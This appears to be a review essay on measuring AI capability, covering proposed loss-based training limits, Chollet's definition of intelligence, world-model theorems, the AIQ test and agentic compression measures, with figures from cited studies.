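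Pachocki also proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which makes their loss per token look lower. Measuring bits per character would correct for this, but only if the companies also used the same test text. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

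### What forecasters and laboratories track instead

Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why loss isn't enough. Loss is excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives these figures from the post:

| OpenAI model | Prediction loss | Capability index |
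|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points.

Kaplan's other two objections apply to limits on loss. Developers could change a model's measured loss by training it differently or reformatting the test. A limit would also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose about half as fast as those of the best open models. If the same holds for the leading companies, freezing loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

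Anthropic proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. For overall capability, the Epoch index has the advantage of including gains from post-training, but it doesn't provide a threshold either. Its single number can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead with 166, it scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

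Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Ten points at one end of an index needn't represent the same improvement as ten points at the other, so how fast progress seems depends partly on the scale. Prediction loss has this problem too, because bits are equal units of code length but not of ability.

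Measures of real work come closer to supplying a human threshold than loss does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The share of research that AI performs has a clear endpoint, when people no longer contribute, and it can rise for years before reaching it. This share is harder to measure than loss because someone has to decide what counts as a contribution. Standardised tests of the relevant skills are also becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these skills are getting harder to measure as they improve.

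## What does a measure of passive prediction leave out?

Critics of compression object that intelligence shows in acting and learning, while a compressor only describes data that someone else has collected. An AI system that does research, for example, has to decide which experiment to run next. A language model makes no such decisions during a prediction test, because the tester supplies all the text and the model only assigns probabilities to what comes next.

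### What a text score doesn't register

A prediction score doesn't measure how well someone gathers data. Suppose one of the 1,000 joints in a cable is broken, and a technician can test whether a signal reaches any given joint. Someone who always tests the middle of the remaining stretch finds the break in about 10 tests, while someone who works along from one end needs about 500 on average. Either record of results takes about 10 bits to encode, because it identifies one joint among 1,000. The slower technician's record is much easier to predict per test, at 0.02 bits compared with 1, so it gets a better score per observation even though each test reveals almost nothing.

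A text prediction score also does not measure a system's goals. A model may predict a careful doctor's writing and a careless doctor's writing equally well, but a patient needs a system that chooses the careful doctor's treatment. The Hutter Prize FAQ acknowledges this by pairing compression with utility maximisation, which means choosing the actions whose expected results are most valuable.

Learning speed affects some compression scores. If a program learns from a file while compressing it, every early mistake adds bits, so a program that learns from fewer examples produces a smaller file. But developers usually report the loss of a finished model, which doesn't show whether the model needed a billion words or a trillion to reach that loss.

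Ordinary loss tests also don't let a model use tools or work longer on a problem. If a text contains the product of two ten-digit numbers, the model has to give probabilities for the digits immediately, while an agent could use a calculator or multiply step by step. Post-training teaches models to use tools and work in steps, even though it tends to worsen their loss on ordinary text.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

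Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, developed the objection about learning into a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person must use general abilities to learn to play chess well, but a chess program's skill may reflect only the intelligence of its programmers.

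Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Each task contributes, on average,

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the score is an average over tasks, weighted by how much we value them. Priors are the useful information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is the useful new information it receives in training. Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. If one needs 0.2 units of experience, it scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. If the other needs 0.5, it scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

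The definition uses the same mathematics as the case for compression. In its basic form, generalisation difficulty is

K(S|T) / K(S)

where S is the shortest program that succeeds on the test, T is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and K(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. If the training program also succeeds on the test, the difficulty is zero. Since these are Kolmogorov complexities, nobody can calculate the score exactly.

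Chollet uses a small example to argue that good learners shouldn't compress their behaviour as much as possible. The training data are two points, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future is "antagonistic to policy compression".

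This is a good argument against keeping only the shortest behaviour that worked in the past, but a much weaker one against lossless compression, which has to preserve every data point. The Hutter Prize FAQ similarly argues that storing apparent noise and spelling errors "allows future reconsideration". Solomonoff's predictor doesn't rely only on the shortest rule either. It would give weight to rules with thresholds of −0.5 and 0, so its prediction for −0.1 would be less certain.

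Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure intelligence over all computable environments. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route between a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. Chollet takes this as evidence that human intelligence is specialised, and recommends testing AI on tasks that matter to people.

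The Hutter Prize and Chollet's definition of intelligence also treat stored knowledge differently. The prize counts every byte of the decompressor, while Chollet's priors include only information that helps with the task. A puzzle solver that also contains an encyclopedia would therefore score only slightly lower under Chollet's definition.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. Defining intelligence as efficient learning also has a more practical drawback as a warning sign, because a system that needed a trillion words to learn to do research would score low on efficiency but could still transform the world. Forecasters therefore also need to track skill, however developers obtained it.

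### Chollet and the defenders of compression

In a 2020 interview, Chollet said he had once believed that cognition was compression, but had come to see compression as only one of the tools cognition uses. He used investing as an analogy. The simplest strategy that would have done well over the past 20 years might be to buy Apple and later Tesla, but a sensible investor holds a mixture of shares because the next 20 years may be different.

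At the launch of the ARC Prize, Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models are a "big interpolative memory" that improves as developers put more knowledge and patterns into it. ARC was meant to resist memorisation by requiring only the basic knowledge of a four- or five-year-old, such as how to count and how objects behave.

A commenter in *Francois Chollet*, a forum thread about the prize, replied that no benchmark is more principled than lossless compression of Wikipedia, and blamed slow progress on a lack of funding. But a principled test can still be uninformative, and more prize money would not have removed the size and hardware limits that kept large language models out of the contest.

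In an October 2025 remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Chollet said that understanding never comes from passively consuming content, and that people have to build and debug their own mental models. If something similar holds for machines, training by trial and error should add abilities that predicting text does not. The recent gains from reinforcement learning fit this view, although those systems started from models already trained to predict an enormous amount of text.

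### How much of acting well is prediction?

The Hutter Prize FAQ replies to the action objection that predicting the environment well is "key for being able to act well".

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result, that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one. The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer. If a competent robot starts the repair, the repair probably has the better chance of success. A tester can offer many such either-or goals to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result.

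The error in such an estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent that never does worse than the best, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and 0.01 with goals of 5,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models.

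The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an action wrecks the machine one time in a thousand, the same 51-step agent's error could be 0.006, six times the true probability, so the agent may not have learned about the danger at all. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needn't have a predictive model.

The theorem assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent can fully observe, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents with incomplete information.

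The theorem is a strong reply to the view that prediction has little to do with action, but it doesn't justify using text loss as a measure of general intelligence. It shows that a capable agent must be able to predict, but a good predictor may still be a poor agent. The predictions are also about the results of the agent's own actions rather than existing text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. A text score, however, counts a bit saved on a surname the same as a bit saved on a diagnosis.

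### Scoring agents in random environments

A natural fix is to let the system act and score the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the Legg-Hutter definition into a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Each environment is a random program in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, extended with an instruction for random output. At each step, the program receives the agent's recent actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. The score is the agent's average reward over thousands of programs.

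Random sampling produces short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. Half of the programs have their rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

Earlier tests based on program length, such as the C-test of 1998, only required the test-taker to continue a sequence. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) classifies the C-test and Solomonoff's predictor as passive, and the Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI as active. Legg and Veness consider a passive test incomplete because the test-taker never has to explore.

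AIQ ranked the agents in the expected order when each trial lasted 100,000 steps. An agent that only tracked the average reward for each action did better than random, standard learning programs did better still, and MC-AIXI, a working approximation of AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did relatively worse because it learned slowly.

The experiment also gives some evidence of how much prediction contributes to an agent's success. Legg and Veness could vary how much history MC-AIXI used for its predictions separately from how many possible futures it simulated before acting. Simulating more futures consistently raised the score, while using more history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of 8. The margins of error were wide, and longer trials might have changed the result, but planning clearly added something the predictor alone did not provide.

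AIQ's main weakness is that it tests agents on random programs, which are nothing like the problems people want AI to solve. Legg and Veness found many of the longer programs incomprehensible. They also describe a related interactive test on which people did no better than a simple learning program, probably because the test's environments followed random patterns. If people score no higher than such a program, we can't use the test to judge when machines are approaching human ability.

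Designers can also leave something important out of a test to keep it practical. *AIXI-style IQ tests*, a forum post, describes a proposed "anytime" test that gets harder as the test-taker succeeds. The test leaves out environments where one mistake permanently cuts the agent off from better rewards. A commenter objects that an agent designed for this test would never learn to consider such mistakes. The reply is that these environments take too long to learn, which is a fair reason to omit them from a short test. But avoiding irreversible mistakes is a large part of acting well in the real world.

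### Counting the bits a whole system still needs

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, keep code length but apply it to a language model together with its tools, documents and search. The sender and receiver share this whole system and the description of the task. The score is the number of extra bits the receiver needs to produce an acceptable answer. There are two ways to send them:

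- If the answer has to match exactly, the sender uses arithmetic coding with the system's probabilities.
- If many answers would do, the sender runs the system with a series of random seeds, numbers that fix its random choices, and sends the number of a seed that gives an acceptable answer. With eight seeds, this takes 3 bits.

If no seed works, the sender encodes the original answer with arithmetic coding instead. The sender also sends one extra bit to indicate which method the receiver should use.

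In the chess experiment, a small language model encoded 6,005 moves from 100 games between people. It needed 9.83 bits per move on its own and 6.55 when a chess program ruled out illegal moves, which suggests that the model had typically given only about a tenth of its probability to legal moves. Even 6.55 bits is a poor result, since a typical position has about 35 legal moves, and giving them all the same probability would take only 5.1 bits. The measure also rewards predicting the moves people played, so a system that found better moves could get a worse score.

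For question answering, Qin and Zhang used 100 questions and a model with 800 million parameters:

| Documents supplied | Average bits per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 24.46 |
| Two irrelevant passages | 21.52 |
| Two relevant passages | 6.17 |
| All ten passages, relevant and irrelevant | 7.34 |

The relevant passages raised the typical probability of the correct answer from about one in 23 million to one in 72. But the experimenters chose the passages, so the result shows how much the right document helps, not how well the system can find it.

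Qin and Zhang also measured the effect of a longer search. The sender summarised a short story, and the receiver rebuilt the story from the summary. Another language model judged whether the characters, events, conflict and ending were the same. The average message took 292 bits when the sender tried one summary, 175 when it sent the best of 8, and 128 when it sent the best of 64. But the sender had the original story throughout, so this search is easier than working on a problem whose answer nobody knows.

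Qin and Zhang call their experiments small and exploratory, and warn against drawing conclusions from them about deployed systems. The story test used only 64 stories, and its results depend on the judge, because a more lenient judge accepts more stories and so reduces the number of bits.

### Are the repaired measures still cheap and hard to game?

The Hutter Prize page presents compression as a way to reduce "the slippery concept of intelligence to hard file size numbers". Anyone can check such a number by running the decompressor and comparing two files, but the repaired measures are somewhat harder to check.

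AIQ is the harder of the two to cheat, because a tester can generate new environments for every agent. But a developer who knows the programming language behind them can specialise in the patterns that short programs in that language tend to produce. Legg and Veness give the example of a language like Lisp, which would make list-based environments more common. They tested only one language, with minor variations. AIQ also takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 environments with 100,000 steps each require a billion actions. MC-AIXI was too slow for the full number of samples in 2011, and a large language model would take far more computation per action.

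Qin and Zhang's measure is easier to game because it doesn't count the size of the model, tools or documents. A developer could store the answers in a document and reduce the message to almost nothing. Qin and Zhang acknowledge that limits on program length and computing power are essential. For example, if any program that passes a set of tests is acceptable, a receiver with unlimited time can try programs until one passes, and needs no message. The story experiment also took a lot of computation for its size, with up to 512 reconstructions per story (64 summaries with 8 seeds each).

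Chollet's approach limits cheating by keeping the test puzzles secret and providing only about three worked examples for each. But people have to write new puzzles, and the score doesn't account for how much the system already knew. Chollet considers it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. That rules out a fair comparison between a person and a model trained on much of the internet.

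Once testers have built realistic tasks, hidden the answers and limited the computing power, they can count how often a system succeeds. Also measuring code length helps most when successes are still too rare to count. Code length can then show progress that a success rate misses, as a bare model's loss on correct answers can, but it can also fall just because the system has learned what answers usually look like.
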